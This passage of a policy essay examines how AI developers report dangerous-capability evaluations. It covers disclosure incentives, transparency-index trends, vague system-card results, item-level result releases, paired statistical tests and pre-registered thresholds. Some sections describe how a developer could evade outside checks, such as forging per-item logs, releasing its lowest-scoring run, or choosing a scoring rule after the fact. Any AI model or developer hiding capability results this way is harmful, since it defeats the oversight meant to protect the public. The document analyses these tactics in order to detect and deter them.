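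The same reasoning applies to a dangerous capability score, where lower is better. Suppose a model's true score is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80, and at first nobody publishes. Readers assume the average, 50, so developers with scores of 20 and 40 gain by publishing. Those still silent have 60 or 80, so readers now assume 70, and developers with 60 publish too. Readers can then conclude that any developer still silent has a score of 80.

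The same incentive should lead developers to replace vague statements with exact ones. A sceptical reader would treat "between 40% and 50%" as 50%, so a developer with a score of 42% would do better to publish the number.

The argument assumes that published scores are true. A developer that can misstate its score by 3 points without much risk may publish an exact number that is wrong, so more disclosure doesn't guarantee less bias. The argument also depends on three other conditions that AI developers often don't meet.

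Readers need to know that the developer has a result, because Dye (1985) showed that if they are unsure, a developer with bad news can pass for one with no news. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with higher scores being worse, and readers think there is a 20% chance that the developer never ran the test. In equilibrium, developers withhold scores above a cut-off equal to the average score that readers expect from a silent developer, which is 69 in this case. So 31% of the developers that ran the test would withhold the result. If readers thought there was a 50% chance that the developer had not run the test, the cut-off would fall to 59, and 41% would withhold it.

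Full disclosure also depends on publishing being free. Verrecchia (1983) showed that a fixed cost of disclosure lets those with the worst news stay silent even when everyone knows they have news to report. If publishing hurts a developer as much as looking 10 points more dangerous, those with scores above 80 will say nothing. Readers will assume that a silent developer's score is 90 on average, so publishing a score of exactly 80 would make a developer look 10 points safer, which only offsets the harm from publishing. The 2.5% risk of a false flag deters publishing in the same way, so a forensic test with heavy penalties can lower the cut-off and lead more developers to stay silent.

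Finally, readers have to draw the right conclusion from silence. In a laboratory game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that players disclosed favourable private information and withheld the rest. Many of the players who relied on these disclosures were "insufficiently skeptical" about what they had not been told, unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards get very little feedback, because the true scores almost never come out. In the example with four scores, if readers always assumed that an undisclosed score was 50, the developers with 60 and 80 could stay silent indefinitely. A VoxEU article on disclosure research concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence implies.

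### Are developers disclosing less?

The most cited evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their main general-purpose model, with one point for each of 100 items. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford's broader AI Index still cited the fall from 58 to 40 in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), and no later edition of the transparency index seems to have appeared.

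The 17-point drop exaggerates the change in behaviour. The 2025 edition added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the 2025 average would have been 49, so they account for about half of the drop. The nine companies that appeared in both years lost only 5 or 6 points on average, and most of the rest of the drop comes from companies that left the index.

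Even that smaller fall is hard to interpret, because both the scoring and the way of collecting information changed. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, 55 were new, and the index became stricter about several others. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, says that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. When a company declined, the researchers searched for the information themselves, and those reports scored about half as much as the ones companies wrote. Some of that difference reflects what companies could reveal in their own reports, and some may reflect which companies declined.

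Changes in score also varied widely around the average. IBM rose by 31 points to 95, the highest score in the index's history, while Meta fell by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6 and Anthropic by 5. Some companies clearly withdrew information. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

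Most of these items have little to do with dangerous capabilities. IBM's published risk results, for example, cover harms such as explicit content and leaks of personal data. The index's items on two kinds of evaluation are the closest to a forensic tester's concerns. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of general ability, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Eight companies met the first standard but not the second, and none did the reverse. If each of the eight had been equally likely to meet only the first standard or only the second, the chance of all eight meeting only the first would be 0.4%. This does not show that they were hiding bad results. Some may not have run risk tests, and the second standard also excludes results published late, as Google's were for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

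A separate survey of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, also found that developers disclosed much more about what their agents could do than about safety. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 25 of 30 leading agents had no published internal safety results at the end of 2025, and 23 had no results from third-party tests. Most of the agents run on models from a few large developers that publish system cards, so part of the gap comes from agent companies relying on those developers' tests.

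### Vague results in system cards

Comparing results within one report reveals more than an industry average, because the same company decides what to publish about each. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic named two kinds of hacking test as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. As Stein-Perlman describes, it gave exact counts for one kind, reporting that the model solved the only easy challenge and one of three medium ones. For the other, it said only that the model achieved "generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so the vaguely reported result was probably the more worrying one.

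Amazon said it had done some adversarial testing of its Nova models but didn't share the results. When Anthropic reported on Sonnet 3.7, it said that one set of biology questions was saturated and so could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. It dropped this caveat for the Claude 4 models, saying only that they were below the threshold.

In 2026, Simula found that Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left out certain details the company had previously disclosed about contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did in the cards Simula compared. A tester who penalised Anthropic for the change without looking at its rivals would be penalising the developer that disclosed the most about it.

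These examples show that developers can already coarsen what they report, with little consequence so far, but none shows a developer doing so in response to a forensic test. Hardly anyone has run such tests on dangerous capability scores, so the prediction that they would cause more coarsening comes from theory.

### Security, competition and other explanations

Developers give several reasons for withholding information, and each of them explains some omissions better than others.

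Competition is the most common reason developers give for withholding information. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the index's 100 items. Google argued that rivals could combine exact figures for computing power with other details to work out its methods. This argument is plausible for computing power and training data, but much less convincing for a score on a virology test, which reveals almost nothing about how to build the model.

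Security can justify withholding the questions and the model's answers, but it seldom justifies withholding the average score. Even where security is a concern, disclosure may be safer than developers suggest. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding other items, yet both describe their protections against model theft in enough detail to earn the index's point.

Saturation is a good reason to stop reporting an ordinary benchmark, but it is usually a worrying result for a dangerous capability evaluation. If every new model passes a test meant to rule out danger, the developer can no longer use that test to show that a model is safe. The developer may be right to retire it, but should report the last score and explain why it retired the test.

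A lack of money or staff time can explain why a company runs few tests or declines to fill in a long questionnaire. One company told the index's researchers that its team was too busy. But Writer and AI21 Labs, both much smaller than Google or Meta, scored 72 and 66. Once a developer has calculated a score, publishing 43% takes no more work than publishing "40–50%".

Wan and colleagues also mention liability, since reporting a risk may make it easier for customers to sue the company if the risk causes harm. Unlike the other reasons, fear of lawsuits would make developers vaguest about their worst results, just as fear of a forensic test would.

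A tester can check whether a developer's vague results are the ones closest to their thresholds. Suppose a developer reports exact scores for six dangerous capability tests and verbal judgements for six others, and re-runs show that the six vague results are the six closest to their thresholds. If closeness had no influence on which results were vague, the chance of this would be 1 in 924. Competition and cost would not usually produce such a pattern, but saturation could, because saturated tests have high scores, so the tester would have to set saturated tests aside first.

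### Remedies and their drawbacks

**Required minimum disclosure** is the most direct remedy. A rule could require every report to give the score, the number of questions, the number of runs and attempts, and whether safeguards were on. It could let developers round scores to whole points, since the table above shows that this doesn't weaken a tester's check, and even five-point bands would be a tolerable compromise. The rule has to be specific. Earlier editions of the transparency index gave companies credit for describing a model's abilities as broadly as "text generation". When the researchers supplied sample answers in 2025, the companies' answers became more alike, which would also help a tester pool them.

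A minimum disclosure requirement works only if someone enforces it. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, searched for these summaries and found five to assess, mostly from small or open-source developers. Four met the standard, so the task is manageable. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none by March 2026, five months before penalties for breaking the Act's rules for these models were due to begin. A developer can also satisfy a minimum requirement by reporting exact scores on weak tests. With 20 tasks and a single run on each side, the minimum detectable bias is 44 points even when the result is fully disclosed.

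**A stated reason for every omission** addresses the uncertainty in Dye's model. If a developer has to say whether it skipped a test, ran it and withheld the score, or has not finished it, readers can tell a withheld result from a test that nobody ran. They then have better grounds for treating silence as bad news. The weakness is that developers can give boilerplate answers, as Anthropic did with its 27 identical ones. A short list of permitted reasons would help, especially if an auditor could check the reasons given against the test logs. Falsely claiming not to have run a test would be a much clearer misstatement than reporting a score 3 points too low.

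**A safe harbour for honest errors** would reduce the risk of publishing exact numbers. A developer that promptly corrected a wrong score and gave access to its logs would face no penalty, so an honest developer would have much less to fear from a false alarm. California, New York and Illinois already exempt false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but a developer may not want to rely on proving that in court.

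Some dishonest developers would also claim the protection. Suppose a check has 19.8% power and the safe harbour excuses every honest developer. Deterrence of a 3-point bias would then be unchanged if the safe harbour also excused about one in eight of the dishonest developers that were flagged. If it excused half of them, the penalty needed would rise from 5.8 to about 10 times the gain. The protection should therefore depend on records that are hard to invent afterwards, such as a complete log of runs, and should not cover a developer that deleted them.

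Giving a regulator the precise results and the public a summary would answer most of the objections about competition and security. The test would keep its full statistical power, and the regulator could publish findings without revealing any company's scores. With six reports a year, each with a standard error of 2.7 points, the regulator could estimate the industry's average bias to within about 2.2 points.

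Outsiders would then depend on the regulator's skill and independence. They could not re-run the analysis or notice a mistake in it, and a regulator with few statisticians might never do the analysis. Developers might also move results they now publish into the confidential annex. A rule could prevent this by treating current disclosure as the minimum and allowing confidentiality only for extra detail. The public summary would still need a number with its uncertainty, because a regulator that announces only "no concerns" leaves out the same detail as a developer that reports its results vaguely.

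## Requesting results for each test item

A disclosure rule could also require developers to release the individual results behind each score. An average doesn't show which questions a model got right or how many attempts it had at each. With a record of every attempt, a tester can detect a smaller bias and can find some errors without running the model. Developers already have this record because they need the individual results to calculate the average.

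### What to ask for

The request should be for one row per attempt, including attempts that crashed or that the developer left out of the score. Each row needs an identifier for the test item (a question or task), the model checkpoint, the settings, the attempt number, the score and the grader. It should also state whether the attempt counted towards the published score and, if not, why. These four invented rows come from a hacking test that allows two attempts per task:

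| Item | Checkpoint | Settings | Attempt | Score | Grader | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-014 | 3 May | A | 1 | 0 | Script 2.1 | Yes |
| H-014 | 3 May | A | 2 | 1 | Script 2.1 | Yes |
| H-015 | 3 May | A | 1 | None | None | No: server crashed |
| H-016 | 3 May | B | 1 | 0 | Reviewer 3 | Yes |

Settings A and B refer to a separate sheet that lists the exact prompt, tools, time limit and randomness setting, and records whether safeguards were on. If the file has no other row for H-015, a tester would ask why nobody repeated the attempt after the crash. The tester would also ask why H-016 had different settings and a human grader. Where it is safe, each row should link to a transcript of the attempt, since a score of 0 could mean the model failed, refused or ran out of time.

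Readers can also use such a file to calculate the score under a different rule. If a model solves an item in c of n attempts, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If a model solves an item in two of ten attempts, its estimated chance of solving that item is 20% in a single attempt and 78% at least once in five. Google's RE-Bench score rose almost fivefold when the company counted several attempts instead of one. Readers with the result of every attempt could have calculated both scores themselves.

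### Why matching items raises power

Suppose a developer reports 85% on a test of 198 questions, and an outsider runs the same test on the same model. If the tester treats the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the gap is

√(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 198) = 3.6 points,

and the minimum detectable bias is 2.80 times that, or about 10 points.

As in the GPQA comparison, the luck of which questions are in the test cancels out of the gap because both sides used the same ones. To remove it from the standard error too, the tester gives each item a difference d, which is +1 if only the outsider's run got it right, −1 if only the developer's did, and 0 if the runs agree. The gap between the scores is the average of d. For an unbiased report, d averages zero, so its variance is the average of d², which is the share of items on which the runs disagree. If that share is 8%, the standard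 error is

√(0.08 / 198) = 2.0 points,

and the minimum detectable bias falls to 5.6 points. With ten attempts per item in each run, the variance is a tenth as large, and the minimum detectable bias is 1.8 points.

The same result follows from Miller's general formula for comparing two models on n shared questions:

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / n).

ω² measures how much the gap between the models' true success rates varies from question to question. The σ² terms are the variances of single answers to the same question, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of attempts. For two runs of one model, ω² is zero. Two attempts at a question with success rate p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one attempt. So 8% disagreement means each σ² is 0.04.

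The 8% is an assumption and may be optimistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many models on many tests and found a regular pattern in how success rates vary between questions. If a model with 85% accuracy follows that pattern, two of its runs would disagree on about 13% of items.

| Comparison | Standard error | Minimum detectable bias | Power against a 3-point bias |
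|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 3.6 points | 10.0 points | 13% |
| Paired, 13% disagreement | 2.5 | 7.1 | 22% |
| Paired, 8% disagreement | 2.0 | 5.6 | 32% |
| Paired, 13% disagreement, ten attempts each | 0.8 | 2.2 | 96% |
| Paired, 8% disagreement, ten attempts each | 0.6 | 1.8 | Over 99% |

Pairing also helps with small hacking tests. For 30 tasks with a success rate near 50%, Wang's pattern implies that the two sides' results would differ on 25% of the tasks. If both sides ran the same tasks instead of comparable ones, the minimum detectable bias would fall from 36 percentage points to 26. It would fall to 8 if each side also attempted every task ten times.

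Both sides need to make the extra attempts. In the example with 8% disagreement, if the developer made only one attempt per item, even an outsider with unlimited attempts could not reliably detect a bias below about 4 points.

For single attempts, the test can be done by hand. Suppose the runs disagree on 16 of the 198 items. If the report is unbiased, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either run. A tester who suspects that the developer's score is too low raises a flag if the outsider's run succeeded on at least 13 of the 16. This is a form of McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass-or-fail results. A split of 13 to 3 is a gap of 10 items, or 5.1 points, whereas a tester who treated the runs as independent would need a gap of 7.0 points.

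An outsider could estimate the disagreement rate from its own repeated runs and get about the same statistical power using only the developer's average, provided both sides used the same questions, settings and number of attempts. The outsider needs the developer's results for each item to confirm that these matched and to find which items produce the gap. Item-level results also give a much better estimate of the noise than overall scores. In Wang's example of 100 questions with five answers each, an estimate from the five overall scores has about 500 times the variance of one from the individual answers.

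Wang warns against ignoring chance in the choice of test questions when measuring a model's ability. A tester checking a developer's report only needs to find out whether the model got the reported score on the particular questions used.

For multiple-choice questions that a model answers immediately, without reasoning, Miller recommends recording the probability it assigns to the correct answer. Two honestly conducted runs would then match almost exactly, so even a tiny gap would need an explanation. The method doesn't work for tasks that involve long reasoning or tools, and the outsider needs access to the probabilities. Turning down the randomness setting is a poor substitute because it can change the average score, which rises from 67% to 75% in one of Miller's examples.

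### The outsider needs the same model

All of these gains require that the outsider can run the checkpoint the developer tested, with the same settings. If the public version differs, as it did with o3, a more powerful test will only flag that difference more often. With ten attempts on each side and 8% disagreement, a safeguard that lowers the public model's score by 2 points would cause a false flag 88% of the time.

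In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make a related case for stable access, meaning that evaluators can keep using a model after the developer has replaced it. They also warn that usage limits on the commercial version may prevent evaluators from collecting enough results.

An outsider should compare two of its own runs, between which there is no true difference, before comparing its results with a developer's. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a null test. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. An error of that size would raise a 2.5% false-alarm rate to between 12% and 22%.

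### Checks that need no re-run

With item identifiers, a tester can see which items are missing, such as the two hacking challenges absent from Google's counts for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose a developer leaves out 4 of 40 tasks, and all four are among the ten that other models solve most often. If the omissions were unrelated to difficulty, the chance of this would be 0.2%. The four tasks could still share a harmless reason for being left out, such as a broken server or a need for internet access.

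Uneven numbers of attempts can be a sign of selective repetition. A developer could repeat every success and count only the second result, which would turn a 50% success rate into 25%. A complete file would then show second attempts on exactly the items where the first succeeded. Honest testers also produce uneven numbers, because they restart crashed runs or spend more attempts on items with erratic results. In that case, the outside tester should check how the developer calculated the average. If a model succeeds in nine of ten attempts at one item and fails its only attempt at another, its success rate is 82% across all attempts but 45% when the two items are weighted equally.

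The tester should also recalculate each published score from the per-item results. Sometimes the number of items is enough to reveal an error. A test of 30 tasks with one attempt each can produce 43.3% or 46.7%, but not 45%. Partial credit, weighting or an average of several runs could explain a 45%, so the tester should ask for the formula before calling the score wrong.

A model that fails easy items while solving hard ones also deserves a closer look. Suppose a test includes ten items that comparable models each solve 95% of the time. A model that does equally well will fail four or more about 0.1% of the time. If someone has changed half of its successes to failures at random, it will appear to fail four or more 87% of the time. But the model might have refused some easy questions because they sounded dangerous, or it might have different strengths from the others.

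The items may also be faulty. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measures how well each item separates strong models from weak ones by correlating the item's score with the total score on the other items. For one item in MMLU, a general knowledge test, the correlation was 0.84. For two others it was close to zero or negative, so failing them is not a sign of weakness or tampering. Estimates of difficulty were fairly stable on a harder version, MMLU-Pro. Estimates from repeated new samples of a larger pool of models had an average correlation of 0.99 with the original ones. A tester could therefore use other models' results to decide which items are easy, though models with similar training may share blind spots.

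Finding grading errors usually requires transcripts. UK AISI reports that analysing transcripts has helped it guard against problems that would undermine its claims about what AI agents can do. Suppose a model fails 99 of 198 items, and a reader checks a random sample of 50 failures and finds no grading errors. This rules out an error rate above about 7% among the failures, so grading errors there could have lowered the score by at most 3.6 points.

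Grading errors are often unintentional, as when a script rejects a correct answer because of its format. They can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a model succeeds on 10% of tasks and the grader is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, the reported score will be 14%, because there are many more failures than successes to misgrade.

If a tester runs five independent checks, each with a 2.5% false-alarm rate, about 12% of honest files will fail at least one. It is therefore better to treat these patterns as questions for the developer than as accusations, and someone has to be responsible for answering them. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a proposed template for test reports, recommends that each report link to a form for challenging its claims and identify the team responsible for responding.

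### OpenEval and Evaluation Cards

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that item-level results should accompany published scores by default, wherever law and ethics allow. Testers produce these results every time they run a benchmark but routinely discard them after calculating the average. Readers then can't tell whether a higher score reflects better ability, a test that has become too easy, or questions that leaked into the training data.

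To show that a common format is practical, the researchers built an archive called OpenEval. It contains over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Each record keeps the original question separate from the text the model received, so a tester could check whether a change in the prompt might explain a low score.

The archive revealed a flaw in a test of basic deduction. In a typical item, the model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must say what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by which models got them right, items with the same correct answer mostly fell into the same group. A model's score therefore depended partly on which animal it tended to name, and nobody could have seen this from the average score. A dangerous capability evaluation with a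 similar flaw could give a capable model a low score even if the developer reported everything honestly.

OpenEval draws on widely used benchmarks, so for dangerous capability evaluations its format is more useful than its results.

The *Evaluation Cards* project works with existing reports instead. It links each score to a specific benchmark, subset and scoring rule, and flags missing information, such as the settings most reports leave out. Its data come partly from Every Eval Ever, a community repository that can store results for each test item as well as averages.

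Evaluation Cards accepts incomplete records, which makes it easier to adopt but also lets a developer appear in it with only an average score. The similarly named EvalCards template has a narrower purpose. Its sample cards list one score per benchmark, so a completed card would not replace a file of results for each test item.

### Who already releases item-level results

The clearest examples come from outside evaluators such as METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete about half the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. The tasks include software engineering and machine learning research, so the results are relevant to whether a model could automate AI research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and analysis code, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) adds data for the newer set of tasks. According to Epoch AI's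 *METR Time Horizons*, each model made around eight attempts at each task.

Outsiders have already used these data. The *Autonomy frontier tracker* uses METR's file of individual runs to compare models by type of task and to estimate how much text they generate per hour of successful work. According to the tracker, a new model may appear in METR's summary before its individual runs are available. The runs come from METR's own tests, so a tester could pair them with a developer's results only if the developer released results for the same tasks and checkpoint.

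Government institutes have also released some item-level results. A report on OpenAI's o1 by US AISI (2024), the American government's AI safety institute, includes a section with results for each task in the hacking benchmark Cybench. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI analysed 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking tasks by agents based on nine models, with ten attempts per model at each task. The paper refers to the models' two developers only as "A" and "B", so readers can't match the results to a system card.

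Among developers, Google came part of the way with Gemini 2.5 Pro by publishing counts of solved hacking challenges.

### Hazardous content

A question about making a pathogen more dangerous may contain harmful information, and a good answer almost certainly does. A developer can withhold both by replacing each question with a code and publishing only the scores, for example that item B-117 scored 0. For multiple-choice questions, the file should leave out the option the model chose, because that option together with a score of 1 would reveal the correct answer.

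A coded file is enough for every check above except the search for grading errors. The codes have to stay the same between releases, or testers can't compare models on the same items. A trusted institute that has the questions could match them to the codes and repeat the test.

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way for anyone to run a sensitive test without seeing the answers. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. Experts write questions and publish each one with the hash of its answer. To score a model, a tester hashes the model's answers in the same way and checks whether the codes match. Other experts answer the questions beforehand, and an auditor keeps only those on which the hashed answers agree, so the auditor can check the quality of the questions without learning the answers.

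Matching hashes works only for short, exact answers, such as the standard name of a chemical, because changing one character produces a completely different hash. It would not suit a test of laboratory troubleshooting or a hacking task that takes hours. The questions also remain public, so the method does not help if the questions themselves are hazardous.

Attackers can also guess. For a yes-or-no question, anyone can hash both answers and see which one matches. Bricman suggests making each hash take about a minute on one processor core. A list of 10,000 candidate chemicals would then take a week to check on one core, but less than two hours on 100 cores. A language model could shorten the search further by putting the most likely candidates first. Hashmarks would therefore protect obscure answers best. They would help outsiders repeat a test, but as Bricman acknowledges, they can't ensure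 that the party being tested is honest.

### Contamination, secrecy and cost

Publishing test questions also risks contaminating the training data of future models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that developers who know which questions are in a test can filter them out of the training data, and that outsiders can use item-level results to look for signs of leaks. It also suggests holding some items back, restricting access to registered researchers, or releasing items after a delay. It acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work in practice. For dangerous capability evaluations, a coded file largely avoids the problem because it contains no questions.

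Commercial secrecy is as weak a reason for withholding each test item's score (zero or one) as for withholding the average. It is a better reason to restrict transcripts, because they may include the developer's prompts and tools, or reasoning that a competitor could use to train its own model.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the first, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, but receive little other information. The second adds substantial information and limited access to the model's internal workings. The third gives comprehensive information and full access to those workings, including the ability to train the model further. Charnock and colleagues argue that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and secure reading rooms, all common in other industries, can reduce the risk of leaks.

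An outsider repeating a test needs only the first level of access to the model, but much fuller information about how the developer ran the test. The developer could reasonably publish the coded scores and settings, give vetted researchers redacted transcripts, and let a regulator or embedded evaluator see everything.

Sharing the scores themselves would take little work. A 400-question test with ten attempts per question produces 4,000 rows, which fit in an ordinary spreadsheet. Testing software such as Inspect, from AISI, already keeps detailed logs. The developer would still have to convert the data to a common format and check them for mistakes.

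Transcripts take far more work to prepare. Many of those in UK AISI's study were over 10,000 words. If all 6,390 had been that long, reading them would have taken one person more than 4,000 hours. A developer could reduce the work by redacting only a random sample, as long as someone else chose the sample.

The outsider also needs time to re-run the test. Ten attempts at each of 30 hacking tasks, at four hours per attempt, add up to 1,200 hours of running time. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To finish in five days, an evaluator would need to run ten attempts at a time without interruption.

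### Invented logs and uniformly weak testing

A dishonest developer that knows how hard each item is and how often two runs normally disagree could invent a whole file that passes every consistency check. A re-run makes this harder, because the invented results have to match the model's real strengths item by item as well as on average.

A developer could more easily run the test honestly and then change a few rows. Turning six successes into failures lowers a 198-question score by 3 points. If the developer's file has one attempt per item, an outsider with ten attempts per item would detect the lower score only about half the time. Failures on items that the model solved in all ten of the outsider's attempts would look suspicious, so a careful forger would change only items that the model sometimes fails. A hash commitment can prove that nobody altered a file after a certain date, but not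 that its rows were true.

A developer could also mislead without falsifying any row, by running the test five times and releasing the complete file for the lowest-scoring run. With one attempt per item and 8% disagreement, this would lower the score by 1.7 points on average, and an outsider making ten attempts per item would detect it only about 11% of the time. If the developer had to make ten attempts per item in each run, choosing the lowest of five runs would lower the score by only 0.5 points.

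Item-level results are least useful when the developer's elicitation was weak on every item. An outsider who copies the developer's settings will get the same low score, and pairing the results by item will only show more precisely that the two runs agree. Google's security researchers, for example, got about the same low hacking score as Meta until they changed the set-up. A settings sheet and transcripts might have raised suspicion earlier by showing that the model was trying to break software without a debugger, but someone would still have had to design and run a better test.

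## Requesting thresholds fixed before testing

A developer can publish the results of every attempt and still wait to see them before deciding what score counts as dangerous. If a model scores 52% on a biology test, the developer can then call 50% an early warning and 60% the real threshold. A threshold constrains a developer only if it is set before the test, along with the other choices that could change the outcome.

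### What a complete threshold contains

A vague threshold might read, "We may consider further safeguards if a model gives novices meaningful uplift," where uplift is the extra ability people gain from using the model. No test score could show that the developer had broken this promise. The table gives a complete threshold for an invented 400-question biology test and lists, for each part, what the developer could do if that part were left unspecified.

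| What to fix | Complete version | If left open, the developer can |
|---|---|---|
| Test and items | All 400 questions of version 2.1 | Drop or replace questions |
| Checkpoint | The version planned for release, with refusals trained out; a new test after any further training | Test an earlier, weaker version |
| Elicitation | A stated prompt, web search and 20 minutes per question | Withhold a tool |
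| Attempts | Ten per question, all counted | Stop when the average looks low |
| Scoring | Share of attempts that select every correct answer | Switch to a rule that gives a lower score |
| Number | 50%, the average of 30 virologists on the same questions | Move the threshold above the score |
| Uncertainty | Reached if the upper end of the 95% interval is 50% or more | Pick the end of the interval that suits it |
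| Action | No release until an outside team has tested the safeguards | Decide that no action is necessary |

How a developer treats uncertainty can by itself decide whether a model is judged to have reached the 50% threshold. If the model answers each of the 400 questions once, a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the interval extends about 4.9 points on each side. Suppose the model scores 46%. A developer that uses the score itself would conclude that the model is below the threshold, while one that uses the upper end of the interval, 50.9%, would conclude that the model has reached it. A developer that acts only when the lower end reaches 50% would not act even if the model scored 54%. For any score between about 45% and 55%, the result depends on the rule. Ten attempts per question would narrow that range to about 47–53%, if the questions are spread evenly from very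 hard to very easy.

The rule also gives the developer a reason to prefer larger tests if it uses the upper end, and small, noisy ones if it uses the lower end. With only 30 tasks, for example, the developer has to act once the model solves 10 under the upper-end rule, but can wait until it solves 21 under the lower-end rule.

Thresholds based on uplift also need a fixed baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many thresholds refer to increasing people's abilities without stating whether the comparison group already has AI. If that group has last year's model, each new model may add only a little, and a series of releases could greatly increase the danger without any one reaching the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar "ratcheting" effect when developers judge a model mainly by comparing it with other models.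 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) avoids this in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons by using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. The threshold depends on whether a model can replace scarce specialists relative to that baseline.

### Choosing a scoring rule afterwards

Suppose a developer has five defensible ways to score a test, and each has an even chance of putting the model below the threshold. If the five results are independent, the chance that at least one falls below is

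1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%.

A developer that chooses its scoring rule before testing has a 50% chance of a favourable result, while one that chooses afterwards almost always gets one, without rerunning the test or changing any data.

In practice the five results would be correlated, because they come from the same answers. If the scores follow a bell curve and every pair has the same correlation, the chance falls as follows:

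| Correlation between scoring rules | Chance that at least one of five falls below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 65% |
| 1 | 50% |

Even when the rules have a correlation of 0.9, choosing one afterwards raises the chance of a favourable result from 50% to 65%. Choosing afterwards can also help a developer whose model is over the threshold. If the true score is one standard error above the threshold, the model scores below it 16% of the time under a single rule and 58% of the time under the most favourable of five independent rules.

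These calculations treat differences between scoring rules as random, but some rules predictably give lower scores. Counting refusals as failures can't raise a score, and counting single attempts instead of several usually lowers it, as it did for Google's first RE-Bench score. A developer that wants a low score can choose such a rule before the test, so outsiders also need to judge whether the fixed rule suits the threat.

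The same experiment can be run in a very large number of ways. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull later estimates towards it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the instructions, the questions, how the number was presented and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed anchoring and presented the result as robust. Some of the variation probably reflects real differences between models and questions, so the range overstates how much a change of scoring alone could alter a result.

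Vaccaro studied behavioural experiments and considers ordinary benchmarks less exposed to testers' choices because their questions and scoring are standardised. Hacking tests that involve tools, time limits and repeated attempts leave more room for those choices than multiple-choice benchmarks do.

Her remedy is preregistration, which means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. In her template, researchers give the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, limits on retries, and a rule for refused or malformed answers. They also report how many prompts they tried beforehand, because a developer could otherwise try fifteen prompts in private, register the one that produces the lowest score, and still follow its plan.

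### What STREAM asks for and what reports contain

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has two requirements on thresholds. The first is that, for each test, a report should state which scores would "rule in" a dangerous capability, meaning they would be strong evidence that the model has it, and which would "rule out" the capability. For full credit, the report must also briefly justify these ranges and state whether the developer set them before or after running the test.

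A test need not provide strong evidence both for and against a capability. In an example from the standard, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skill. Because the multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work, a model that fails them probably can't do the work either. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence of the skill and would lead to further testing.

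The second requirement concerns the overall conclusion. The report should state what evidence would have changed it, and whether the developer registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. The standard's example has five conditions, and the developer moves the model to a higher risk level if at least three are met:

- The model scores above the human expert average on two or more benchmarks.
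- It improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points.
- Attackers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal testers find a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger protections.

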